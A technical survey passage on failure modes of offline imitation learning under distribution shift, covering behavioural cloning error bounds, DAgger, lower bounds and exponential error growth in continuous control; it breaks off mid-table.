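# Failure modes of offline imitation learning methods under distribution shift

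## Learning a policy from recorded demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. The expert is usually a person, sometimes another program, and the recordings show the situations the expert was in and what the expert did there. The approach suits tasks in which good behaviour is easier to show than to write down. Its main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a reward that scores the system's own attempts. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether a person grades the behaviour or demonstrates it. Engineers use imitation learning to train robot arms and driving systems, and language models also learn by imitation when they are trained on written example answers.

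Offline imitation learning is the strictest form of learning from demonstrations. The system learns from a fixed set of recordings, without trying out its behaviour or asking the expert further questions during training. Problems arise once the system acts on its own, because its actions determine which situations it meets next, and the expert may never have been in them.

### States, actions and policies

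For a car that has to stay in its lane, the state $s$ at each step is the car's position across the lane, its heading and its speed, and the action $a$ is the angle of the steering wheel. The transition $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, which for a car depends on the tyres and road surface. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi$ the learner's. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the expert took in them. A rollout is a run in which the learned policy chooses the actions, which affect the states that follow.

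The number of steps in the task is its horizon, $H$. The return is the sum of the rewards for each step of a run, where the reward might be 1 for every step on the road and 0 otherwise. For tasks without a fixed end, the return usually weights the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later steps count less. A discount of 0.99 corresponds roughly to a horizon of 100 steps. The imitation learner has no access to the reward, and the return is used only to evaluate the learned policy.

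With a distribution over starting states, this setup is a Markov decision process, the field's standard formalism. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### How often a policy visits each state

Much of the theory rests on one further object, the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, define it as a weighted sum over the steps of a run. Let $p_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. Then

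$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values add up to 1. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) omits it, which changes only the scale. Summing over actions gives $d_\pi(s)$, the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state $s$.

In a small example, the road is a chain of three states: centre, edge and off the road. The car has two actions, straight and turn. In the centre, going straight keeps the car there and turning takes it to the edge. At the edge, turning brings it back to the centre and going straight takes it off the road, where it stays. The expert starts in the centre and always goes straight, so all of the expert's occupancy is on the pair (centre, straight).

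Now suppose a learner goes straight in the centre with probability 0.99, turns by mistake with probability 0.01, and at the edge always goes straight. It is still in the centre at step $t$ with probability $0.99^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$,

$$d_\pi(\text{centre}) = 0.01 \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (0.99 \times 0.99)^t = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.9801} \approx 0.5025.$$

The car reaches the edge one step after a mistake, which gives $d_\pi(\text{edge}) = 0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.5025 \approx 0.0050$. The remaining 0.4925 of the probability mass is off the road. With a reward of 1 for each step on the road, the expert's discounted return is 100 and the learner's is about 51.

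A second learner makes the same mistake just as often in the centre but always turns at the edge. Its occupancy is about 0.990 in the centre and 0.010 at the edge, and its return is the full 100. The two learners follow the same policy in the centre, and every recorded state is in the centre, so no test on the demonstrations can distinguish them.

Ho and Ermon use the fact that an occupancy measure determines its policy, since dividing $d_\pi(s,a)$ by $d_\pi(s)$ gives $\pi(a \mid s)$. At a state the expert never visits, both occupancies are zero and the division is undefined, so even a perfect record of the expert's occupancy measure doesn't determine what the expert would do there.

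### What offline training allows

In the offline setting, the learner may use the recordings in any way, such as holding some back for testing, weighting some more heavily than others, or estimating the transitions from the recorded ones. It may not run its policy in the environment or ask the expert what to do in states missing from the recordings. Seo and colleagues give the usual reason, that such interaction is often infeasible or expensive.

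Other kinds of imitation learning relax these limits. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, runs the policy in the environment throughout training but cannot query the expert. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner runs its policy, and the expert then labels the states the policy reached.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, suggest how much the missing information matters. They started from openpilot, a driver-assistance model in production use, and trained it further on human driving recordings alone. The resulting policy scored 0.77 out of 1 on 433 simulated scenes. They then let the policy drive in the simulator while a program with access to the map computed the right path from wherever the car was. Training on those corrections raised the score to 0.91. In a separate trial, longer training on the recordings brought the planned path closer to the human one but increased crashes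 and road departures.

The table lists the families of methods and how each relates to the limits of offline learning. It largely follows the survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

| Family of method | Works offline? |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (supervised learning of the expert's action) | Yes |
| Interactive imitation, such as DAgger | No |
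| Adversarial imitation, such as GAIL | Usually not, though offline versions exist |
| Matching of visited states, such as DemoDICE | Yes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Some versions |
| Imitation from observation (states without actions) | Some versions |

### ALVINN and four sources of shift

Pomerleau recognised this difficulty early in the method's history. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* in 1988, learned from 1,200 simulated road images and no human driving. It steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods. Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a person's driving, and warned that it would then need examples of recovery from mistakes as well as examples of accurate driving.

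The next version of the network did learn from a human driver, in about five minutes. Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that because a person keeps to the middle of the road, the network gets no examples of the van out of position. To supply them, software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side or up to 6 degrees off its heading. A simple steering model supplied the action that would bring it back. This works for a van on a road because the correct steering can be calculated from geometry, but there is no such formula for a robot hand that has half dropped a cup.

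Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use. People use the term for four problems with different causes, and straying from the centre is only one of them. ALVINN was affected by more than one.

The policy's own errors change the states it meets. For example, if a driving network lets its van drift, it has to steer from a position that no driver showed it. The policy's occupancy measure, $d_\pi$, therefore differs from the expert's, $d_E$, unless the policy copies the expert exactly. The two differ even if the recordings are a fair sample of the expert's driving, every recorded action is right, and the road stays the same.

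Recordings can sample some states too often and others too rarely, even when the expert's action is correct in every recorded state. Pomerleau saw that a long straight stretch of road near the end of training would make the network forget how to handle curves and always steer straight ahead. Seo and colleagues give the example of sensors that record at different rates in different rooms, which makes some rooms too common in the data.

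The environment's dynamics may also change between recording and use, so the recorded action may no longer be the right one. On a wet road, for example, the same steering angle can make the car follow a different path. ALVINN had a mild version of this problem. A person drove the van at about 4 miles an hour during training, but the network later drove it at up to 20, so it travelled further between steering decisions.

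Demonstrations may mix good and bad behaviour, as when drivers briefly steer the wrong way. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau picked a third of the outgoing training images at random so that examples the network could not learn correctly would not accumulate.

Strictly, covariate shift means that the states differ between training and use while the correct action in each state stays the same, so the term covers only shifts caused by the policy's own errors or by uneven sampling. Reweighting the recordings can correct uneven sampling, but it cannot add states that the recordings lack. Missing states are a failure of coverage, which is the extent to which the data include the states and actions that the learned policy will encounter.

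### Error on demonstrations and error in rollouts

The ordinary way to test a machine-learning model is to hold back part of the data and measure the error there. For a policy this means keeping some demonstrations out of training and checking how far its actions differ from the expert's. With $\ell$ as the measure of disagreement, the held-out demonstrations estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E}\big[\ell(\pi(s), \pi_E(s))\big], \quad \text{while a rollout depends on} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\big[\ell(\pi(s), \pi_E(s))\big].$$

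The two expressions differ only in which states they average over. Estimating the rollout error requires the expert's actions in states that only the learner reached, and these are not available in offline training. In the three-state example, both learners have a held-out error of 1%, but one spends half its discounted time off the road. In the worst case, the total error of behavioural cloning grows with the square of the horizon.

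Driving models can do much worse when they control the car than when they are scored on recorded human drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded human drives, four of the models succeeded in 86–95% of turns. When the same four drove by themselves in simulators, they passed between 9% and 68%, depending on model and simulator. NAVSIM and the simulators differ in more than the states the models encounter, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift. A narrower comparison in the study used one model in one simulator. Inside junctions, the model's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2–3% of frames when the car stood where the human driver had been, and on 12% when the car had driven there itself.

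Whether a small error grows depends on what the policy does next. On straight road, the models usually steer a drifting car back. On one of the simulators, four of them completed 87–91% of straight stretches that were as long as the turns they often failed.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared held-out error with the results of 930 real attempts by a low-cost robot arm to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. Among five sets of models trained on 200 demonstrations, the lower the held-out error, the lower the success rate. The set with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. This pattern is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored the models over different numbers of future steps. But two sets scored over the same number of steps had nearly identical errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts.

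Almost all of that difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrator always moved eventually, so no held-out demonstration contains this failure. A plausible explanation is that a policy that copies the demonstrator's short initial pause is nearly right on the recordings, but in a rollout, standing still leaves it in the same state, so it stands still again. When Cowling cut the initial pause from the training data, one type of model went from 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

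Held-out error is still a partial guide to success. Within each type of model, Cowling found that lower error went with more success, though no more closely than the number of demonstrations did. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently, but that better-chosen test data and measures bring the offline result closer to driving quality. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods between the overall NAVSIM score and driving in a simulator. A rank correlation only compares order, so the best of the eight methods can still be bad at turning.

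Only part of the gap comes from unfamiliar states. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that scores on recorded data also penalise good manoeuvres that differ from the human driver's.

These failures matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Choosing demonstrators who follow the rules and discarding recordings that break them vets behaviour only in the recorded states. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) distinguish a policy's aptitude, its ability to do the task, from its alignment, which they measure by the share of steps in a rollout that violate a stated rule, here called the misalignment rate. They report that methods which add recordings of mixed quality to the expert's often produce misaligned policies, even when every expert demonstration follows the rule. The added recordings may break the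 rule, so the policy's own errors may not be the only cause.

A high return doesn't guarantee safe behavior either. Suppose the edge of the lane is a cycle path that the expert never enters. The learner that always turns back from the edge still earns its full return of 100, but it spends about one step in a hundred on the cycle path.

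## Behavioural cloning and how its errors grow with task length

Behavioural cloning turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the label. Given $N$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, it searches the set $\Pi$ of policies the learner can represent for the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. This means minimising the log loss,

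$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{H} -\log \pi\big(a_t^{i} \mid s_t^{i}\big).$$

If the policy gives a recorded action probability 0.99, that action adds 0.01 to the loss. An action with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, engineers often use the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one instead.

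This loss covers only the recorded states, so two policies with the same loss can have very different returns, as on the three-state road. The maximum gap depends on the length of the task and how much a mistake reduces the return.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classic answer. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in a state the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $H$ steps. This average is what a test on held-out demonstrations estimates. Then

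$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon H^2.$$

To see why, suppose the expert and the learner start in the same state and the same chance events decide the transitions for both. As long as the learner has picked the expert's action every time, the two runs are identical. The first disagreement falls on step $i$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_i$, because until then the learner is in a state that the expert reached. The probability that the runs have separated by step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$.

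After the separation, the error rate on the expert's states gives no information about the learner's behaviour. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the learner earns 0 at every step where the expert earns 1. The expected loss at step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, and adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \varepsilon_i = \sum_{i=1}^{H} (H-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \le H \sum_{i=1}^{H} \varepsilon_i = \varepsilon H^2.$$

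One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can spoil. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is about half of $\varepsilon H^2$. The lecture *Introduction to Imitation Learning & the Behavior Cloning Algorithm* derives the counterpart for discounted tasks, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the horizon.

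In some decision problems, the expected loss reaches the full $\varepsilon H^2$. *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018) gives an example with three states, which can be pictured as a junction, a left road and a right road. Each run starts at the junction, where the expert always turns left and then stays on the left road. The learner drives perfectly on the left road, but at the junction it turns right with probability $\varepsilon H$. It has no examples from the right road and picks a wrong action at every step there. The junction is only one of the $H$ steps in a demonstration, so the learner's average error on the expert's states is exactly $\varepsilon$. Its expected loss is $\varepsilon H \times H = \varepsilon H^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the learner takes the wrong road in one run out of ten and averages 10 wrong actions per run.

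That example puts all the error in one place, but errors spread over the whole run can also grow quadratically. Kääriäinen studied a program that labels the items of a sequence one after another, using the previous label to help choose the next. It is trained with the correct previous label but has to rely on its own in use. Suppose that every true label is the same and that the program repeats the previous label except when it slips, with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. One slip then makes all the later labels wrong until a second slip reverses it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes a formula for the expected number of wrong labels in this case. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it gives about 4.7 in a sequence of 100 and about 284 in a sequence of 1,000.

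### Recoverability

Take a policy that errs with probability 0.001 at every step, and suppose first that an error can never be undone, so that the step where it happens and all later steps fail. The probability that step $t$ fails is $1 - 0.999^t$, and the expected number of failed steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big(1 - 0.999^t\big) = H - 999\,\big(1 - 0.999^H\big).$$

If each error costs only the step where it happens, the expected number is $0.001 \times H$.

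| Expected failed steps at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $H = 100$ | $H = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each error costs one step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Errors are permanent | 4.9 | 368 |
| Upper bound, $\varepsilon H^2$ | 10 | 1,000 |

Making the task ten times as long multiplies the number of failed steps by 10 in the first row and by 75 in the second, even though the held-out error is the same throughout.

Ross and colleagues put the cost of an error into the theory. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected return from step $t$ onwards if the action in state $s$ is $a$ and the expert chooses every action after it. A task is $\mu$-recoverable if

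$$Q_t(s, \pi_E(s)) - Q_t(s,a) \le \mu$$

for every state, action and step. In other words, $\mu$ is the most that a single wrong action can cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small for a car that has drifted slightly on an empty road. On the three-state road it is as large as the rest of the run, because going straight at the edge takes the car off the road for good.

Now let $\varepsilon'$ be the learner's error rate on the states that the learner itself visits. Then

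$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \mu H \varepsilon'.$$

In the proof, the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later changes the outcome only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and a disagreement adds at most $\mu$ to the loss. After $H$ such moves the learner acts throughout, and the total added loss is at most $\mu H \varepsilon'$. This bound grows linearly in $H$ if $\mu$ is small, but quadratically again if $\mu$ is as large as $H$.

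A small $\mu$ alone does not guarantee that behavioural cloning will perform well, because the bound depends on $\varepsilon'$ and the demonstrations only let us measure $\varepsilon$. Cowling's robot arm, for example, stood still for a whole attempt, even though a person could easily have set it moving at any moment.

DAgger makes $\varepsilon'$ small by asking the expert about the learner's own states. It works in rounds:

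1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the expert states what it would have done in each state the policy reached.
3. The new pairs of state and action join the old ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

In early rounds the expert may also take some of the actions, because a poor policy would otherwise fill the collection with states that a better one never visits. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu H$, at least one of the policies has a shortfall of at most $\mu H \varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected over the rounds. The bound is useful only if some policy in $\Pi$ can copy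 the expert in the bad states the learner reaches as well as in the good states the expert reaches. DAgger outperformed the earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. The simulator corrections in *Lao Siji* also followed this approach.

### The worst case for every offline method

The quadratic bound limits how bad a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can be, but it leaves open whether a better use of the same demonstrations would avoid the problem. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, settled this for tasks with a finite set of states $S$. They point out that behavioural cloning would never produce the bad policy in the junction example, because a single demonstration shows the right action at the junction and on the left road, which is enough to reduce its loss to zero.

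Their analysis therefore starts from the number of demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic and the learner copies it in every state the demonstrations cover, the learner makes mistakes only in the states they miss. A state that the expert reaches at step $t$ with probability $p$ is missing from all $N$ demonstrations at that step with probability $(1-p)^N$. The product $p(1-p)^N$ is below $1/N$ for every $p$, so the missing states together account for less than $|S|/N$ of the expert's time on average. Substituting $\varepsilon = |S|/N$ into Ross and Bagnell's bound gives an expected shortfall of at most $|S|H^2/N$.

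Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that for any method there is a task on which the shortfall is at least this large, up to a constant factor. In their construction, the expert's action always earns the reward, and the next state comes from the same distribution each time. That distribution contains one common state and many rare ones, each with probability $1/(N+1)$. Any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. The expert may also act differently in the same state at different steps, so seeing its action in a rare state at step 5 doesn't show what it would do there at step 50. Any given rare state is missing from the recordings of a given step with probability about 0.37, and a learner that reaches a missing state has to guess the expert's action.

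No offline method can do better than guess in these states, because the demonstrations contain nothing about them. In the worst case, therefore, no offline method beats behavioural cloning by more than a constant factor. With 100 states and 100 steps, reducing $|S|H^2/N$ to a single lost step requires a million demonstrations. With the same number of states and 1,000 steps, it requires a hundred million.

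The lower bound also holds for a learner that may query the expert during its $N$ runs. Any action other than the expert's leads to the dead end, where the learner learns nothing from the expert's answers. It therefore learns most by following the expert throughout, which gives it the same data as $N$ ordinary demonstrations. This does not contradict the guarantee for DAgger, because $\mu$ is as large as the horizon in this task.

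If the learner has an exact model of the environment's transitions, Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-MD method reduces the shortfall to about $|S|H^{3/2}/N$. It copies the expert in every state that appears in one half of the recordings. In other states, it uses the model to choose actions that make its runs resemble the other half. Even with the model, no method can guarantee a shortfall below about $|S|H/N$.

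### Log loss over whole trajectories

Two properties of the hard task produce the $H^2$ factor. A single mistake can reduce the total reward by as much as $H$, and the learner has to learn each step separately. Many real tasks have neither property. For example, a language model solving a mathematics problem gets one mark for the whole answer, however long it is, and uses the same weights at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) worked out what behavioural cloning can guarantee in such cases, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates their main results.

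Their analysis considers the probability of a whole run. Under a policy $\pi$, the run $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$ has the probability

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{H-1} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The factors for the starting state and the transitions are the same for all policies. Minimising the log loss over single actions therefore also finds the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most likely. A measure of the difference between two such distributions over runs is the squared Hellinger distance,

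$$D^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)} - \sqrt{P_{\pi_E}(\tau)}\Big)^2 = 1 - \sum_\tau \sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)\,P_{\pi_E}(\tau)},$$

which is 0 if the two policies produce the same runs equally often and 1 if they have no run in common.

Log loss keeps this distance small for a classical statistical reason. Averaged over the expert's runs, the square root of the ratio $P_\pi(\tau)/P_{\pi_E}(\tau)$ is at most $1 - D^2$. For $N$ independent demonstrations the average of the product is at most $(1-D^2)^N$, which is no more than $e^{-ND^2}$. By Markov's inequality, this also limits the probability that $\pi$ fits the recordings at least as well as the expert's own policy does. A policy that is far from the expert is thus very unlikely to win. Allowing for all $|\Pi|$ candidates, the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies

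$$D^2 \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The argument needs $\pi_E$ to be in $\Pi$, because the expert's own policy is the rival that every bad candidate has to beat.

It remains to translate the distance into lost reward. For a deterministic expert, suppose the learner gets through a run in full agreement with the expert with probability $q$. Then $D^2 = 1 - \sqrt{q}$, which is at least half of $1 - q$, so the learner departs from the expert in at most a share $2D^2$ of its runs. (If $q$ varies from run to run, averaging gives the same result.) A run without a departure loses nothing, and a run with one loses at most $R$, the largest total reward that a run can earn. Hence

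$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2R \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

This bound does not depend on the horizon. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner departs from the expert in at most 3.4% of its runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. For neural networks, which have infinitely many possible parameter settings, a measure of the network's complexity replaces $\log|\Pi|$.

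This result and Ross and Bagnell's bound are both correct, but they start from different assumptions. Their bound starts from an average error rate, which doesn't determine how many runs contain a mistake. At $H = 100$, a rate of 0.001 could mean one mistake in every tenth run or 100 mistakes in every thousandth run, and the bound has to allow for the first case. Log loss directly limits the share of runs with any mistake, because each demonstration tests a candidate policy over an entire run.

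### What still depends on the horizon

The bound can still depend on the horizon $H$ through $R$ and $\log|\Pi|$. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with $H$. If the learner chooses a separate policy for each step from $|\Pi_1|$ candidates, then $\log|\Pi| = H \log|\Pi_1|$, which contributes another factor of $H$. When both conditions hold, the bound grows quadratically, as does the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues.

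If the expert's policy is stochastic, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the task length, even when the learner uses one policy for all steps. The bound then depends on the square root of the distance, and the shortfall is of order $R\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$. For example, suppose the expert flips a coin at the start to choose between two roads, one of which earns $H$ and the other nothing. From $N$ demonstrations, the learner estimates the coin's probability with a typical error of $1/(2\sqrt{N})$. If the error favours the worse road, the learner loses $H/(2\sqrt{N})$. Limiting this loss to one step's reward takes $H^2/4$ demonstrations, which is 2,500 for $H = 100$ and 250,000 for $H = 1{,}000$.

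The quadratic growth here comes from sampling noise, not compounding error, because unfamiliar states play no part in it. Averaged over many sets of demonstrations, errors in favour of each road cancel out. This is why Rajaraman and colleagues could prove an average shortfall of only $|S|H^2 \log N / N$ for random experts as well, though an engineer with one set of recordings cannot rely on that average.

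| Number of demonstrations needed for a fixed shortfall | Total reward fixed | Reward at every step ($R = H$) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, one policy for all steps | Independent of $H$ | Grows as $H$ |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | Grows as $H$ | Grows as $H^2$ |
| Random expert, one policy for all steps | Independent of $H$ | Grows as $H^2$ |

Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They trained policies with log loss for a range of horizons. The shortfall did not change with the horizon in Walker2d, and it fell slightly as the horizon grew in BeamRider. These results fit the theory and are evidence against the idea that cloned policies always deteriorate on longer tasks. They are weaker evidence for the mechanism, because a task where small mistakes do little harm would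 also give flat curves.

Contrary to the older account, the errors of behavioural cloning do not always grow quadratically with task length, and in the favourable cases of the table a longer task needs no more demonstrations. But the held-out error rate is still of little use for predicting a rollout, because the same rate is compatible with every row of the earlier table of failed steps. The new guarantee also does not hold if the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, in which case errors can again grow with the horizon.

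### When expert queries are still worth having

When data is counted in whole demonstrations, behavioural cloning with log loss does as well in the worst case as any method that queries the expert. In practice, methods with queries often do better. The unit of counting may partly explain this. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count the states the expert has to label. Their variant of DAgger, called STAGGER, runs the current policy, asks the expert about one randomly chosen state from the run, and updates the policy. For a deterministic expert within $\Pi$, STAGGER's shortfall after $M$ labels is about $\mu H \log|\Pi| / M$.

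Behavioural cloning with $M$ recorded labels has only $M/H$ demonstrations and a shortfall of about $RH \log|\Pi|/M$. Querying is therefore worthwhile as long as a label given on request costs well under $R/\mu$ times as much as a recorded one, or well under 100 times as much for a task with $R = 1{,}000$ and $\mu = 10$. In tests on four simulated robots with 1,000 steps per run, STAGGER matched or beat behavioural cloning on several with half as many labels, though the gain was small on the easier ones. Li and Zhang also describe a hybrid that uses existing demonstrations to rule out candidate policies before querying, which suits projects that already have recordings.

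Sriraman and colleagues offer a different explanation, that real experts make slips. In their model, the expert takes the intended action with probability $1-\eta$ and a random one otherwise, and the learner has to match the return the expert would get without slips. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations offline learning needs grows as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. For a slip rate of 1%, this factor is 2.7 at 100 steps and about 23,000 at 1,000 steps. A long recording almost always contains a slip, so the recordings rarely show how a faultless run would continue. If the learner can query the same imperfect expert in states the learner itself reaches, the amount of data it needs grows only as a power of $H$.

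They tested this with small language models that added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out the intermediate results. Behavioural cloning learned fastest when the teacher made no errors. In the noisy condition, each token that the teacher wrote had a 20% chance of being random, and after the first random token all the rest were random too. Behavioural cloning then learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. The standard form of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores its tokens, also failed. It reached perfect accuracy when the student always wrote its most probable token, which kept random errors out of the runs that the teacher scored. Querying the teacher was therefore not enough by itself. The noise in this test was much harsher than the typing errors that partly motivated the model.

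The horizon-free bound for a deterministic expert also assumes that the learner can reproduce the expert's actions exactly. This is possible with a few discrete actions, but a learned steering angle is always slightly off, and in continuous control these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

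## Continuous actions and exponential error growth

Counting how often the learner disagrees with the expert is useless for a steering angle, because if the expert steers 5 degrees, 4.99 degrees and 40 degrees both count as disagreements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple estimation task. A learner sees $n$ exact values of an unknown function whose slope is at most 1, and has to predict the function elsewhere. Its typical error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but in the worst case it still never predicts a value exactly.

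Ross and Bagnell's bound then has $\varepsilon = 1$ and equals $H^2$, which exceeds the total reward of the task. The horizon-free result for log loss is also uninformative, because the learner and expert share no trajectories and the Hellinger distance between them stays at its maximum of 1.

Rounding every action to a grid makes exact matches possible again but introduces a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that methods that learn each step's policy without using data from later steps cannot, in general, improve on a total error of order $H$ times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues' results imply that the rounding error can even grow exponentially. The total error therefore depends on how the small remaining difference between learner and expert changes over later steps.

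### A one-dimensional example

Take a car on a road that slopes away from the middle on both sides. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the centre line in metres and $u_t$ the steering correction, following control theory's usual letters for state and action. The car moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t.$$

The expert plays $u_t = -0.7x_t$, which gives $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t$, so any deviation halves at each step. An imitator plays $u_t = -0.1x_t$ instead, which gives $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t$.

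If every demonstration stays within a millimetre of the centre line, the imitator's action never differs from the expert's by more than 0.0006 on the recorded states. But in a rollout, a deviation of one millimetre grows by 10% at each step. The car is 12 centimetres from the centre after 50 steps and $0.001 \times 1.1^{100} \approx 13.8$ metres away after 100.

The example shows how much harm is possible despite a small error, but a sensible learner would avoid this particular mistake. Both policies are straight lines, so a single exact recording away from $x = 0$ is enough to determine the slope of $-0.7$. The car is also unstable, since its deviation grows by a fifth at each step without steering. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that exponential growth can occur even when the learner is sensible and the system is stable without steering.

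### Stable systems

A system is stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this property. Take two runs of the same system with different starting states, $x_1$ and $\tilde x_1$, and different actions, $u_k$ and $\tilde u_k$. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that, for all such pairs of runs,

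$$\|x_{t+1} - \tilde x_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - \tilde x_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t} \rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - \tilde u_k\|.$$

A difference from many steps ago therefore has almost no influence on the present. A system is open-loop stable if this holds when the actions are fixed in advance, and closed-loop stable under a policy if this holds when the policy chooses actions in response to the state. The car is closed-loop stable under the expert but not open-loop stable.

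If the learner's own policy keeps the closed-loop system stable, errors stay small, and the excess cost is at most $C(2+L)/(1-\rho)$ times the learner's total action error on the expert's states. Here $L$ limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state, and the cost is assumed to change no faster than the states and actions do. The factor does not depend on the horizon. However, an offline learner does not know the dynamics, so it cannot check whether its policy keeps the system stable.

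### The lower bound for stable systems

Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of tasks in which the system is stable both on its own and under the expert, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. From $n$ demonstrations, a learner can reach an action error of order $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's states, where $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as a power of $n$. But for any method that produces a simple policy, there is a task in the family on which the expected excess cost is at least

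$$c\,\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

A simple policy here is one whose average action depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it. Its randomness, if any, is the same in every state. $M$ limits how sharply the policy can curve, and $c$ is a constant. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for $H = 100$ steps and about 2.3 million for $H = 300$. If $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as $1/n$, adding 100 steps multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 130.

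The proof relies on two systems that produce the same recordings. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the actions $u$ and $v$ act on one coordinate each. With one choice of constants, the systems and their experts are as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
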